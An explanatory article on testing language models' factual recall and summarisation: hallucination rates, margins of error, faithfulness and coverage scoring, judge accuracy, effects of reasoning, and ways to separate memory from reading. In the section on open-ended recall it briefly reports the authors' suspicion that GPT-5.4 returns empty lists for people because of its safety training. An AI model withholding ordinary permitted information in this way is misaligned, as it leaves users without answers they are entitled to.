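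Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. A low rate is impressive only alongside decent accuracy, because a model that always abstains has a hallucination rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%, but it is unlikely to be one of the most knowledgeable models available.

Accuracy can also go up without making a model more reliable. On the older questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Claude Fable 5 (67.2% compared with 65.4%) but had a higher hallucination rate (72.6% compared with 63.6%), so their net scores were level.

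Artificial Analysis ran Claude Fable with a "fallback" setting, in which a different model may answer questions that Anthropic's safety system flags. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 in June, this happened in about 8% of tasks across all its tests, and AA-Omniscience was one of the tests most affected. So the 79% probably describes what a customer would get, but it is slightly less reliable as a measure of what one model has stored.

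### How many questions are enough

Knowing one founding date is hardly any evidence of knowing another, so a handful of questions can't show how much a model knows. The uncertainty from sampling is easy to calculate. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

In the main FACTS results, GPT-5's accuracy on the 2,104 recall questions is 55.8% (55.7% in the detailed results). The formula gives a margin of 1.96 × √(0.558 × 0.442 / 2,104) = 0.021, which matches the published 2.1 percentage points. With 100 questions, the margin would have been 9.7 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

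Breaking a score down by topic leaves few questions in each topic. AA-Omniscience originally averaged 143 questions per topic, which gives a margin of error of about 8 points for a model that gets half of them right. A difference of a few points between two models on one topic, such as a branch of law, is therefore mostly noise.

When two models answer the same questions, the comparison between them is somewhat more precise than their separate margins suggest. Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in accuracy. If o3 and GPT-5 disagreed in this way on 20% of the FACTS questions (an invented figure), the margin on the difference would be about 1.9 points, compared with 3.0 if they had answered separate sets. The actual difference was 1.3 points, so on either calculation it could easily be chance.

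The formula assumes that the questions are independent draws from the population. A set of 119 questions about Colombian towns gives much less information than 119 unrelated questions. The formula also doesn't account for mistakes in the answer key. Sampling estimates what share of facts a model knows but doesn't show which ones, so someone whose work depends on the tax rates of 27 particular countries should ask about all 27.

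### Facts that a model has stored but can't recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* measures how often models fail because they never stored a fact and how often because they couldn't retrieve it, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. The test has ten questions about each fact. Two check whether the model stored the fact by supplying the source text, and the model has to pass only one of them. Four check whether the model knows the fact, and it has to pass all four. The other four are multiple-choice versions.

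Each model answered every question eight times, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and had to be right in more than half of the gradable responses to pass.

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts without reasoning, and 11–12% even with it. Most of their errors were therefore failures of retrieval. Small models more often failed to store the facts at all. In Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google, the version with 1 billion weights failed to store 85% of the facts, and the version with 27 billion failed to store 23%.

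The size of this gap depends a lot on the definitions, because a fact counts as stored if the model passes at least one of two questions, but as known only if it passes all four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each question would count as having stored 99% of the facts and as knowing only 66%, even though every question was equally hard. Real questions about the same fact aren't independent, so this example overstates the effect. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when asked in the order in which the source presents them, but still failed on about one in six. The gap therefore seems real, but the headline numbers probably make it look bigger than most users would find it.

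Strong models miss obscure facts mainly because they fail to retrieve what they have stored. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and recalled 84.6% of those it had stored. For the least visited pages, the figures were 94.5% and 63.3%. Models also do worse when a question reverses the order in which the source presents a fact. GPT-5's recall fell from 82.9% to 74% on such questions. This disadvantage disappeared in the multiple-choice versions, so a multiple-choice test can make a model's recall look better than it will be in use.

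Reasoning helped most where recall was weakest. It let models trained to reason recover 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they apparently hadn't stored.

*Thinking to Recall* investigates why reasoning helps models answer questions that need no working out. Its main method is to ask a model the same question 100 times and check whether any answer is right. Turning reasoning on raised the share of questions with at least one right answer for all three models tested, and nearly doubled it in some cases. When the answer is a year, a lucky guess is likely in 100 attempts, so the results for single attempts are easier to interpret.

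Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from the extra computation. In one experiment, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%, and on a second set of simple factual questions from 45.7% to 55.4%. On SimpleQA Verified, more filler helped only up to about 2,000 tokens, after which performance declined.

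The content of the reasoning matters too. The researchers extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the improvement. In one case the model couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal until it had listed the earlier ones. (Counting along a list is arguably a small procedure in its own right, so this example is less pure than it looks.)

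A model may also recall related facts incorrectly, which can lead it to a wrong answer. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when all the facts in the reasoning were correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions produce more errors in both the reasoning and the answers, which explains some of this difference, but a smaller gap remained among answers to the same question.

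Testers should always report the reasoning setting with a recall score. If a model does badly, it is worth rerunning the questions it missed with reasoning switched on, and then with the paragraph that precedes the fact in a source text. If the model then answers correctly, it has stored the fact, and better prompting may be enough to retrieve it. If it still fails, the user will probably have to supply the fact.

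### Asking for everything at once

All of these tests cover only the facts that someone thought to ask about. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) proposes an alternative called BeQu, in which the model is given the name of an entity and has to list every fact it can recall about that entity. Each fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as a firm's name, "founded in" and 1923.

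The full test has 10,000 subjects, which Giordano and Razniewski drew at random from Wikipedia and then filtered to remove very short or ambiguous entries. For each subject they collected the Wikipedia article and up to 20 other web documents. A judge model then compares the tested model's list of statements with these documents. *Precision* is the share of the listed statements that the documents support, and *recall*, in this narrower sense, is the share of the documents' statements that the list covers.

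Twenty models were tested on a sample of 500 subjects. No model had a recall, the share of reference statements it covered, above 35%. Gemini 3 Flash had the best balance, with a precision of 64.0% and a recall of 34.9%. GPT-5 Nano had the highest precision, 92.8%, but a recall of only 8.9%.

The models may have learned some or all of the other 65% too. The documents yield about 110 statements per subject, many of them trivial, while the prompt suggests 50 to 100 or more facts for very popular subjects and as few as 5 or 10 for less popular ones. Changing the suggested numbers moved GPT-5.4's recall between about 21% and 27%.

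Recall scores also depend on how readily a model answers. Claude Opus 4.6's recall rose from 17.2% to 30.6% when it had more room to reason. It listed about 23 facts per subject instead of 11 and returned an empty list for 15 of the 500 subjects instead of 90. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 out of 100 people, far more than for any other kind of subject, and Giordano and Razniewski suspect that its safety training makes it less likely to discuss individuals.

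When measuring precision, the judge will mark some correct statements as unsupported, because twenty web pages don't contain everything that is true about a subject. The judge also agreed with human graders only about 80% of the time, much less often than judges do on short answers with a known solution. BeQu is therefore better at showing what a model produces when it isn't asked for specific facts than at measuring how much it has stored. Fixed questions remain the better choice for someone who knows which facts they need.

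An open-ended prompt works well for catching fabrication because the tester can ask about things that don't exist. Giordano and Razniewski made up 100 names, such as the "Valdora Strait", for which the right response is an empty list. GPT-5.4 invented facts for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91. This check needs no reference documents and almost no grading, so it is easy to add to any recall test.

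## Testing summarisation and other skills on supplied material

When the prompt contains the material, grading the answers becomes harder than choosing the questions. A founding date is right or wrong, but a document can have many good summaries, and even a good one may contain a small mistake.

### Setting the task

The source texts should resemble the ones the model will be given in use, and they should be new to it. Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, tested summaries drawn from 16 whole novels. They chose books published mostly after January 2025 so that the models wouldn't have trained on them. A company's internal documents also work if they have never been online, or a tester can change the names or facts in an older text.

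A model's score for summarising short texts is poor evidence of how well it summarises long ones. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,800 conversations of 128 to 32,000 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 covered 71.5% of the important facts in everyday chats but only 42.6% in meetings, which were far longer and had more speakers.

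The prompt should state who will read the summary and how long it should be. Zhou and colleagues asked only for a summary of the conversation, which left open what it should include. That is acceptable for a general comparison of models, but not when the summaries are meant for a particular reader. The prompt should also tell the model to use only the supplied text, because otherwise it can reasonably add some background.

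The tester then grades faithfulness, coverage and concision separately, because a single overall grade would hide the trade-offs between them. *Faithfulness* is whether the source supports every claim in the summary, *coverage* is how much of the important content the summary includes, and *concision* is how well it avoids unimportant content. A model that copies out the whole document gets full marks for faithfulness and coverage but scores poorly on concision. If it writes a single accurate sentence instead, the summary is faithful and concise but may leave out nearly everything.

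### Grading one summary by hand

Suppose the source is this invented passage about a pump maker:

> The brothers Karl and Emil Brandt founded the firm in Graz in 1923 to make hand pumps for farms. In 1951 it moved to a larger site and began making electric pumps. A fire destroyed its foundry in 1968, and it has bought in its castings ever since. In 2004 the family sold 60% of the shares to a Swiss group but kept control of the board.

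The reader is a purchasing manager deciding whether to buy from the firm. Before looking at any summary, the tester lists the key facts for this reader: the firm makes electric pumps, it buys its castings from other firms, a Swiss group holds most of the shares, and the family controls the board. The model then writes the five sentences below, and the tester splits them into separate claims.

| Sentence in the summary | Claims | Supported claims | Key fact included |
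|---|---|---|---|
| The Brandt brothers founded the firm in Graz, Austria, in 1923. | 4 | 3 | None |
| It first made hand pumps for farms. | 1 | 1 | None |
| It began making electric pumps in 1951. | 1 | 1 | Electric pumps |
| A fire in 2004 destroyed its foundry, so it buys in its castings. | 3 | 2 | Castings |
| The family has sold most of the shares to a Swiss group. | 1 | 1 | Swiss majority |

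Zhou and colleagues' formulas give three scores:

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims = 8/10 = 80%

coverage = key facts included / all key facts = 3/4 = 75%

concision = sentences with a key fact / all sentences = 3/5 = 60%

The two unsupported claims are that Graz is in Austria and that the fire happened in 2004. The missing key fact is the family's control of the board. Without it, the manager may conclude that the Swiss group runs the firm, even though the sentence about the shares is accurate. Faithfulness doesn't measure omissions like this, which is one reason to measure coverage too.

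These scores depend on the tester's choices. For an anniversary brochure, the founding date would be a key fact and the first sentence would no longer count as padding. If the tester counted the first sentence as one claim, the word "Austria" would make all of it unsupported, and faithfulness would drop from 80% to 71%. The formula also weights a wrong fire date the same as a wrong owner. The tester should therefore set the rules for splitting claims in advance, and may want to count serious errors separately.

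Coverage also depends on how detailed the key facts are. Deng and colleagues had models write summaries in answer to questions about the novels, and sorted the key facts into main themes, supporting ideas and fine details. On analytical questions, the six main models included 76–90% of the themes, 43–54% of the supporting ideas and 11–27% of the details. Summaries are supposed to leave out detail, so the low coverage of details isn't clearly a failure. However, it was up to 10 percentage points lower when the relevant passage came from the middle of the book than when it came from the beginning or end, which a reader would have no reason to want. A good set of source texts therefore has important facts in the middle as well.

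### True but unsupported

The summary is correct that Graz is in Austria, but the claim is still unfaithful, because faithfulness depends on whether the source supports a claim, not on whether the claim is true. A summary can also be faithful but false, for example if it repeats the date 1923 from the company history when the firm actually dates from 1921.

The usual terms for this come from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020). The paper uses "hallucination" for anything in a summary that the source doesn't support, even if it is true. The hallucination rate in recall tests counts only wrong answers, so the two figures aren't comparable. An *intrinsic* hallucination misuses information from the source, as when the pump summary gives the fire the date of the share sale. An *extrinsic* one adds something that isn't in the source,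 such as "Austria". In one of the paper's examples, a BBC article about the Conservative candidate for mayor of London doesn't give the year of the election, but a model's summary and the journalist's own both correctly added "2016".

Three trained annotators judged each of 2,500 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, most written by models and some by journalists. More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations, which add information that isn't in the article, were wrong. A tester could therefore treat nearly every addition by a 2020 model as an error. Current models know far more, so more of their additions are probably true, and the tester has to decide how to score those.

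Researchers haven't settled whether a summary may add information that isn't in its source. Maynez and colleagues favoured accepting additions that are true and improve the summary, but noted that the field had no consensus. *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of summaries with human annotations, used finer labels. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) explains that FaithBench annotators marked an addition as "benign" if general knowledge supported it and "questionable" if they couldn't classify it clearly. Agreement between annotators on these two labels was low.

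It is better to judge an addition by what the reader will do with the summary. Adding "Austria" helps someone who has never heard of Graz. But a lawyer who reads a summary of a witness statement will take everything in it as the witness's words, so an added fact is an error even if it is true. Likewise, a doctor will assume that everything in a summary of a patient's notes came from the notes. Additions are also risky when the document is meant to replace what people already believe, as with a new price list. And if the user has told the model to use only the document, any addition breaks that instruction.

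Even a reader who welcomes background can't tell which claims came from the supplied text and which came from the model's training. The tester can report true additions separately from false or contradictory claims (the pump summary has one of each), so users can apply their own standard.

### FACTS Grounding

Google's FACTS Grounding, the best-documented large test of this kind, follows the strict view. Cheng and colleagues describe its second version, which has the same tasks as the first but new judges. Each human-written task contains a document or set of reviews of up to 32,000 tokens, a request that needs a long answer, and an instruction to use only the supplied material. The tasks include summarising, answering questions and rewriting documents in fields such as finance, medicine and law.

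The task writers had to avoid requests that needed creativity, expert knowledge, mathematical or logical reasoning, or interpretation of an author's tone or intent. The test therefore measures little beyond reading and reporting, and a high score is only weak evidence that a model can analyse a contract, not just report its contents.

Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, check each response against the document. A judge fails the whole response if it finds even one informative claim that the prompt doesn't support. The pump summary would fail because of "Austria" alone. The score is the share of responses that pass, averaged over the two judges. Cheng and colleagues use judges from two companies because models tend to favour their own output.

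Failing a response for a single unsupported claim penalises long answers. If each claim has an independent 98% chance of being supported, a response with 10 claims passes 82% of the time and one with 40 claims passes 45% of the time. A model could therefore raise its score by writing less.

To prevent this, the judges also disqualify responses that don't properly address the request, and these count as failures. In one published example, the user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The response is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue", which the document supports but which gives no reasons. Because this check is pass-or-fail, it probably catches empty answers more reliably than answers that give only two of five reasons. FACTS Grounding therefore tests faithfulness and sets a minimum standard for coverage, but it doesn't measure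 concision.

### How far to trust the judges

Cheng and colleagues compared possible judges with human ratings of 320 responses. Their published percentages imply that people rated 252 as grounded (fully supported) and 68 as ungrounded. The counts in the table were calculated from the same percentages.

| Judge | Ungrounded responses caught, of 68 | Grounded responses wrongly failed, of 252 | Accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 |
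|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 | 75.9 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 | 71.6 | 65.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (used in the first version) | 10 | 3 | 80.9 | 56.9 |
| A rule that passes everything | 0 | 0 | 78.8 | 44.1 |

A rule that passes everything is more accurate than either of the current judges, simply because most responses are grounded. Cheng and colleagues therefore chose judges by *macro-F1*, which gives the rare class as much weight as the common one. For each class,

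F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

and macro-F1 is the average over the classes. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the F1 for ungrounded responses is 2 × 33 / (2 × 33 + 35 + 42) = 0.46. For grounded responses it is 0.85, and the average is 0.65. The new judges are a real improvement on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which let through 58 of the 68 ungrounded responses. But Gemini 2.5 Flash still misses about half of them, and GPT-5 misses about a third.

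Errors at this rate make models look more alike than they are. On average, the two judges passed 78% of the grounded responses and 42% of the ungrounded ones. Suppose these rates held for every model, and ignore disqualified answers. A model with a share g of grounded responses would then score

score = 0.78g + 0.42(1 − g) = 0.42 + 0.36g

A model with 80% grounded responses would score 71%, and one with 70% would score 67%, so a real difference of ten points would appear as less than four.

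The judges may also treat models differently, so a small gap in scores does not always hide a large one. If they wrongly failed an extra 5 in every 100 grounded responses from the better model, perhaps because of how it phrases things, its score would drop by four points and its lead would disappear. The judges' error rates probably do vary between models. The formula can't produce a score below 42%, yet the lowest published score is 29.3%, so either the judges disqualified many of that model's answers or they were stricter with it. The published margins of error, about two points for most models, would not account for this variation. A gap of two or three points on FACTS Grounding is therefore very weak evidence that one model is more faithful than another.

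These estimates are rough. The share of ungrounded responses that Gemini 2.5 Flash catches has a margin of error of about 12 points, because there are only 68 such responses, and some of the human ratings may be wrong.

Other comparisons also give reasons for caution about automatic judgements of faithfulness. In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, Yuan and Zhang (2025) had people and a GPT-based judge rate the faithfulness of summaries from five systems. The judge gave every system an average of at least 4.96 out of 5, while the human averages ranged from 3.98 to 4.42. On *FaithBench*, automatic detectors reached only about 50% accuracy, but the benchmark uses articles chosen because detectors often disagreed on them, so ordinary summaries should be easier.

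Model judges do much better when they have less text to check a summary against. When Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o check summaries against an entire novel, it scored 52.9% for agreement with experts, hardly better than a coin toss. Their own method, which gives the judge only the relevant passage of about 4,000 tokens, scored 91.6%. But a claim based on another chapter may then look unsupported.

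Zhou and colleagues had their judge check one claim at a time. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of supported claims it accepted and the share of unsupported claims it rejected, was 87.1%. For whole responses on FACTS Grounding, balanced accuracy is about 66% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 70% for GPT-5. The texts differ, so this isn't a clean comparison, but splitting a summary into claims seems well worth the extra work. The tester should still read a sample by hand, including responses that the judge passed.

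### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

Reasoning helps models recall facts. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 tested whether it also helps them summarise, and reached different conclusions.

*Reasoning or Not?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared three reasoning models with three similar non-reasoning models at summarising dialogues from four collections, which ranged from phone messages to long meetings. The reasoning models did worse on almost every measure. On SAMSum, a collection of messenger chats, DeepSeek-R1 scored 43.9 and its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, scored 47.2 on ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person. R1 also took 22 seconds, compared with 3 for V3. Three judge models mostly preferred the summaries written without reasoning, but the judges were the same three non-reasoning models being compared, so their preferences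 add little evidence.

Zhou and colleagues found large benefits from reasoning when they checked summaries against lists of key facts instead of human-written summaries. The table shows the summaries' scores, in percent, without and with reasoning.

| Models | Coverage | Concision | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 60.1 → 71.7 | 75.8 → 83.4 | 96.2 → 95.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, two versions | 59.8 → 68.9 | 76.9 → 83.6 | 95.3 → 93.9 |
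| GLM-4.6, off and on | 57.3 → 61.7 | 81.4 → 85.8 | 95.5 → 95.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, off and on | 55.2 → 60.0 | 77.6 → 81.6 | 94.2 → 93.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, off and on | 50.9 → 56.8 | 76.6 → 81.3 | 92.9 → 92.6 |

The last three rows are the fairest comparison, because each compares a single model with reasoning off and on. In those rows, coverage rose by four to six points and faithfulness hardly changed. The larger gains in the first two rows may partly come from other differences in training. The summaries contained about 22 claims on average, so a faithfulness of 95.5% means roughly one unsupported claim per summary.

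Both studies tested DeepSeek's models and used some of the same dialogue collections, so their results probably differ mostly because they scored the summaries differently. The human-written summaries in SAMSum average 20 words, while the models wrote 27 to 30. When Zhou and colleagues graded human-written summaries from their own collections in the same way as the models', the human summaries covered only 39.1% of the key facts, compared with 81.7% for GPT-5's. If a human summary leaves out most of the key facts, a model summary that includes more of them will match it less closely and get a lower ROUGE score.

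In one short chat from Jin and colleagues' dialogue study, Oli reports a car accident on Circle Drive and mentions that he was trying to get to the Circle Mall. Pavel adds that nobody died. The human summary gives the place and mentions that nobody died. R1 also included who said what and that a friend was relieved, which Jin and colleagues reasonably considered too much. But the human summary places the accident near the mall, which nobody in the chat states, so a score based on similarity to that summary would reward a model for making the same unsupported guess.

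The studies also define concision differently. Jin and colleagues looked at length, whereas Zhou and colleagues measured the share of sentences that contain a key fact, so a long summary can still get the top score. Zhou and colleagues' measure may also favour reasoning models, because one of them, Gemini 3 Pro, drew up the lists of key facts, and people reviewed only the ones it later flagged as doubtful. Other reasoning models may pick out the same facts as important.

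Yuan and Zhang's results on faithfulness at first seem to contradict those of Zhou and colleagues. Yuan and Zhang tried eight ways of prompting GPT-4.1 to reason about a summary and compared the results with a plain prompt and with three reasoning models, using 100 documents from each of eight collections. Across these 12 set-ups, those whose summaries more closely resembled the human ones tended to be less faithful (a correlation of −0.685). GPT-5 scored highest on faithfulness in both automatic and human evaluations.

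However, GPT-5 differs from GPT-4.1 in many ways besides reasoning. When Yuan and Zhang changed only how much GPT-5 reasoned, more reasoning made its summaries less faithful and no closer to the human ones. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash were erratic. On scientific papers, one measure of faithfulness was 0.88 without reasoning, 0.98 with a reasoning budget of 256 tokens and 0.75 with 1,024. The within-model comparisons in both studies therefore give little reason to expect that reasoning makes summaries more faithful.

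Deng and colleagues found the exception when they compared a Qwen model with a version further trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. On questions about novels, the reasoning version scored 6.9 points lower on coverage and 12.8 points higher on faithfulness, the reverse of the pattern in conversations. They compared only one pair of models, and the extra training may have changed more than the reasoning. Reasoning may also help more with books, where models are much less faithful to begin with.

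Reasoning is probably worth the extra time when a document is long and omissions are the main worry. When a single unsupported claim would do serious harm, the tester should measure faithfulness with reasoning on and off, using the documents that matter. Newer models have overtaken all the models these studies tested, which is another reason to repeat the comparison.

### Combining skills at random

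To measure skill more broadly, a tester needs tasks that the model can't have practised in exactly the same form. *SKILL-MIX* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2024) proposes generating them at random. It starts with 101 language skills, such as using a metaphor, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as gardening. Each prompt names k randomly chosen skills and one topic, and the model must show all the skills in a text of at most k − 1 sentences. In one example, the model must write two sentences about sewing that contain a metaphor, a red herring (a distracting irrelevance) and modus ponens (the inference from "if A then B" and "A" to "B").

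The prompt defines each skill and gives an example, so the task doesn't depend on recalling what modus ponens is, and the model only has to combine the skills. A judge model awards one point per skill and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length limit.

The scores are now dated. GPT-4 earned full marks on 94% of prompts with two skills, 52% of those with four and 29% of those with six, counting the best of three attempts. Most other models failed almost completely on prompts with three skills. The test also showed that some models did well on public rankings without being good writers. Tigerbot-70B-Chat ranked above LLaMA-2-70B-Chat on a popular leaderboard, but earned full marks on only 6% of two-skill prompts, compared with 28% for LLaMA-2-70B-Chat.

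The number of possible prompts grows very quickly with k. In a stricter version, Yu and colleagues removed 17 common skills, leaving 84. Five skills can be chosen from 84 in about 31 million ways, which gives 3.1 billion prompts across the 100 topics. This alone doesn't rule out memorised answers, since the training text is also enormous, so Yu and colleagues estimated how often a given combination would occur in it.

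They put the average frequency of a skill at no more than 1.44% of sentences, that of a topic at no more than 0.22%, and the size of the training text at no more than 50 billion sentences. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of matches for a prompt with five skills is at most

0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50,000,000,000 ≈ 0.07

So at most about 7% of the prompts have a match in the training text. GPT-4 earned full marks on about 12% of the five-skill prompts in the stricter version. Even if it succeeded on every prompt that had a match, the remaining 5% of prompts, more than a third of its successes, must have used combinations it had never seen. With six skills, the expected number of matches per prompt falls to 0.001, so nearly all of the 8% of prompts on which it earned full marks must have used new combinations. With four skills, the expected number is almost 5, so this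 argument can't show that any of its successes used new combinations.

The weakest step is the assumption that skills occur independently, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs of skills. Skills that go together in persuasive writing, for example, could turn up in the same passage more often than the formula predicts. The researchers also based their estimates on a public collection of text, because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's training data. And a new combination can still contain familiar parts, such as a stock metaphor. The argument shows that GPT-4 could combine skills in new ways, but not that every phrase was original.

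Yu and colleagues found signs that even when a test uses random prompts, training a model on answers to such prompts raises its score. They therefore published only 10 of the skills and 10 of the topics. Grading is also difficult. When five researchers graded the same answers, their grades differed from one another by more than their average differed from GPT-4's.

The same idea works for supplied documents. A tester with 20 documents could write 15 requirements that are easy to check, such as putting events in date order, leaving out sums of money or explaining technical terms for a new employee. Each prompt would combine one document with three requirements chosen at random. That allows 455 combinations per document, or 9,100 possible prompts, from a few hours' work. Some requirements will conflict, so the tester should read the chosen prompts before using them.

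## Separating recall from skill when a task needs both

Answering "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" takes two facts and the step of using the first to find the second. A model can answer from memory if it has stored both facts, but even if it has stored neither, it can still answer if it gets the right pages and reads them well. To find out whether a score reflects memory or reading, a tester has to change what the model can remember while keeping the rest of the task the same, but every known way of doing this also changes something else.

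### With and without the documents

The easiest approach is to compare a model's closed-book and open-book answers to the same questions, but when both are right, the model may have either read the open-book answer in the text or remembered it.

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, tried to build a test that models couldn't answer from memory. They joined single-fact questions into chains of two to four steps, and required that a model need the supplied text for every step and the previous step's answer for every step after the first.

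The condition on later steps guards against shortcuts. One question in HotpotQA, an older test, is about the satirical novel for which the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* is best known. Only one person in the supplied text is known for a satirical novel, so a model can answer without working out who the author is. Such shortcuts matter more in longer chains. A model with an independent 90% chance of getting each step right will get every step right on only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of four-step questions, but a shortcut to the last step works equally well however long the chain is.

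The condition that questions require the text has not held up, because Llama-3.3-70B can answer some of them without documents. In *From RAG to Memory*, Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2025) report that on a sample of 1,000 questions, the model's F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, was 26.1 out of 100 without documents and 48.6 with the best search system they tried. On HotpotQA, it scored 47.3 without documents and 75.5 with search.

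Part of the reason is that models have improved. Trivedi and colleagues checked for recall with Longformer, a small model by current standards. They also ran this check only on the first question of each chain, partly because the shortcut filter already removed some of the later ones. So even in 2021 they hadn't shown that models couldn't answer the later questions from memory.

The 22.5-point difference between 48.6 and 26.1 measures reading skill only if the model still uses its memory in the same way when it has documents, which is doubtful. With passages from LightRAG, another search system in the comparison, the MuSiQue score fell to 1.6, so the model apparently failed to give many answers it could have produced without them.

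A better use of the two runs is to report open-book accuracy separately for the questions the model misses closed-book. The tester should ask each question closed-book several times, since a model may fail to recall a stored fact on the first try. Different models will miss different questions, so a fair comparison should use only the questions that all of them miss.

Trivedi and colleagues also made an unanswerable version of each question, in which the supplied paragraphs don't contain the answer to one of its steps. The right response is then that the text isn't sufficient. A model that still gives the correct answer has either remembered something or found a shortcut, so these versions are a useful check on recall even now that the original questions have leaked into models' memory.

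### Documents that contradict memory

The way a tester writes an altered document, such as the company history that gives 1931 instead of 1923, strongly affects how often models follow it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares earlier experiments that seem to disagree. When researchers swapped one name for another in a passage, models still gave the remembered answer 47% of the time. When others supplied fluent text arguing for the false answer, models followed it 96% of the time. With 50 to 100 passages instead of one, fewer than 3.6% of answers came from memory.

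*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* attributes the difference between 47% and 96% to the quality of the evidence, which seems right. Swapping a single detail often leaves others that reveal the true answer. If a history's date is changed from 1923 to 1931 but the text still mentions a fiftieth anniversary in 1973, a model that answers "1923" may have read it more carefully than one that answers "1931". The tester should also change everything that depends on the altered fact.

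The kind of fact matters too. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that contradicting text persuaded models less when the fact changes over time or is disputed, and that whether a fact was of this kind predicted persuasion better than its popularity did. A test built from founding dates may therefore overstate how well a model will follow a new price list.

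A model can also be wrong to follow the document. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites an experiment in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks that call for stored knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained plausible text that contradicted that knowledge. The prompt has to state which source the model should trust. Otherwise, when an answer departs from the document, a tester can't tell whether the model misread the document or reasonably doubted it.

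*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of conflict: between a document and the model's memory, among the supplied documents, and within what the model has stored. A model with contradictory stored facts may answer "1923" to one phrasing of a question and "1921" to another. Because it has no single remembered answer for a document to contradict, the tester should try several phrasings closed-book before altering anything.

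Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, tested how seven models handle contradictions among documents, using 5,781 examples. In some, the model had to pick out the correct answer from conflicting evidence. The best accuracy was 68.0% when the conflict involved dates, 61.5% when one source contained misinformation, and 44.3% when the model had to find a flaw in a chain of inference.

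The other examples asked for a balanced summary of sources that were all legitimate. Yang and colleagues estimated how much each source contributed to a summary by measuring how likely the summary was with and without that source. For documents about different things with the same name, the first source accounted for 69.0% of the contribution in Llama-3.1-8B's summaries. These examples had about three sources on average, so an even share would be about a third. Measuring faithfulness doesn't reveal this imbalance. When gpt-oss-20b summarised opposing viewpoints, 92.5% of its claims were supported by the sources, the highest figure of the seven models, but it still used the sources unevenly.

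These tests don't completely remove the effect of stored knowledge, since a model with some medical knowledge will more easily spot a false medical claim. But they do test how well a model weighs one text against another, which tests that set a document against the model's memory don't. Rerunning each item with the documents in a different order is an easy way to check whether position affects the answer.

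### Replacing the names

Another option is to change the names so that the model's memory is useless. Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) did this with news stories in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*. They turned the bullet-point summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles into about a million fill-in-the-blank questions, many of which could be answered without reading the article. A model trained on the Daily Mail could fill in the X in a headline about a bra that helps "beat breast X" just because the newspaper so often writes about beating cancer.

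Hermann and colleagues replaced every name in their news stories with a marker, such as ent212, and reshuffled the markers each time they used a story. One question asked which producer would not press charges against the television presenter Jeremy Clarkson. Someone who remembered the news could answer "Oisin Tymon" without reading the article, but they would need the article to know that his marker was "ent193".

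Removing recall from a task doesn't guarantee that the rest takes much skill. The markers kept remembered names out, but they didn't make the reading hard. On the CNN stories, the right answer was the most frequent marker in the article 30.5% of the time. In *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) got 73.6% and 76.6% on the two collections with fairly simple systems, and believed these scores were close to the highest possible. *Attention-over-Attention Neural Networks for Reading Comprehension* (2016) cites their work as evidence that the anonymisation was less effective than expected.

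Markers also remove information a reader would normally have, such as whether a name belongs to a person or a city. Later tests mostly use invented names of the right type.

### The same world under invented names

*SYNTHWORLDS* is the most thorough test of this kind. Gu and colleagues took a connected set of 161,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and renamed the people, places and organisations. They kept related names consistent, so when Vancouver became Metronis, George Vancouver became Altheon Metronis. They also shifted every date by 39 years, which preserves the order of events and the time between them.

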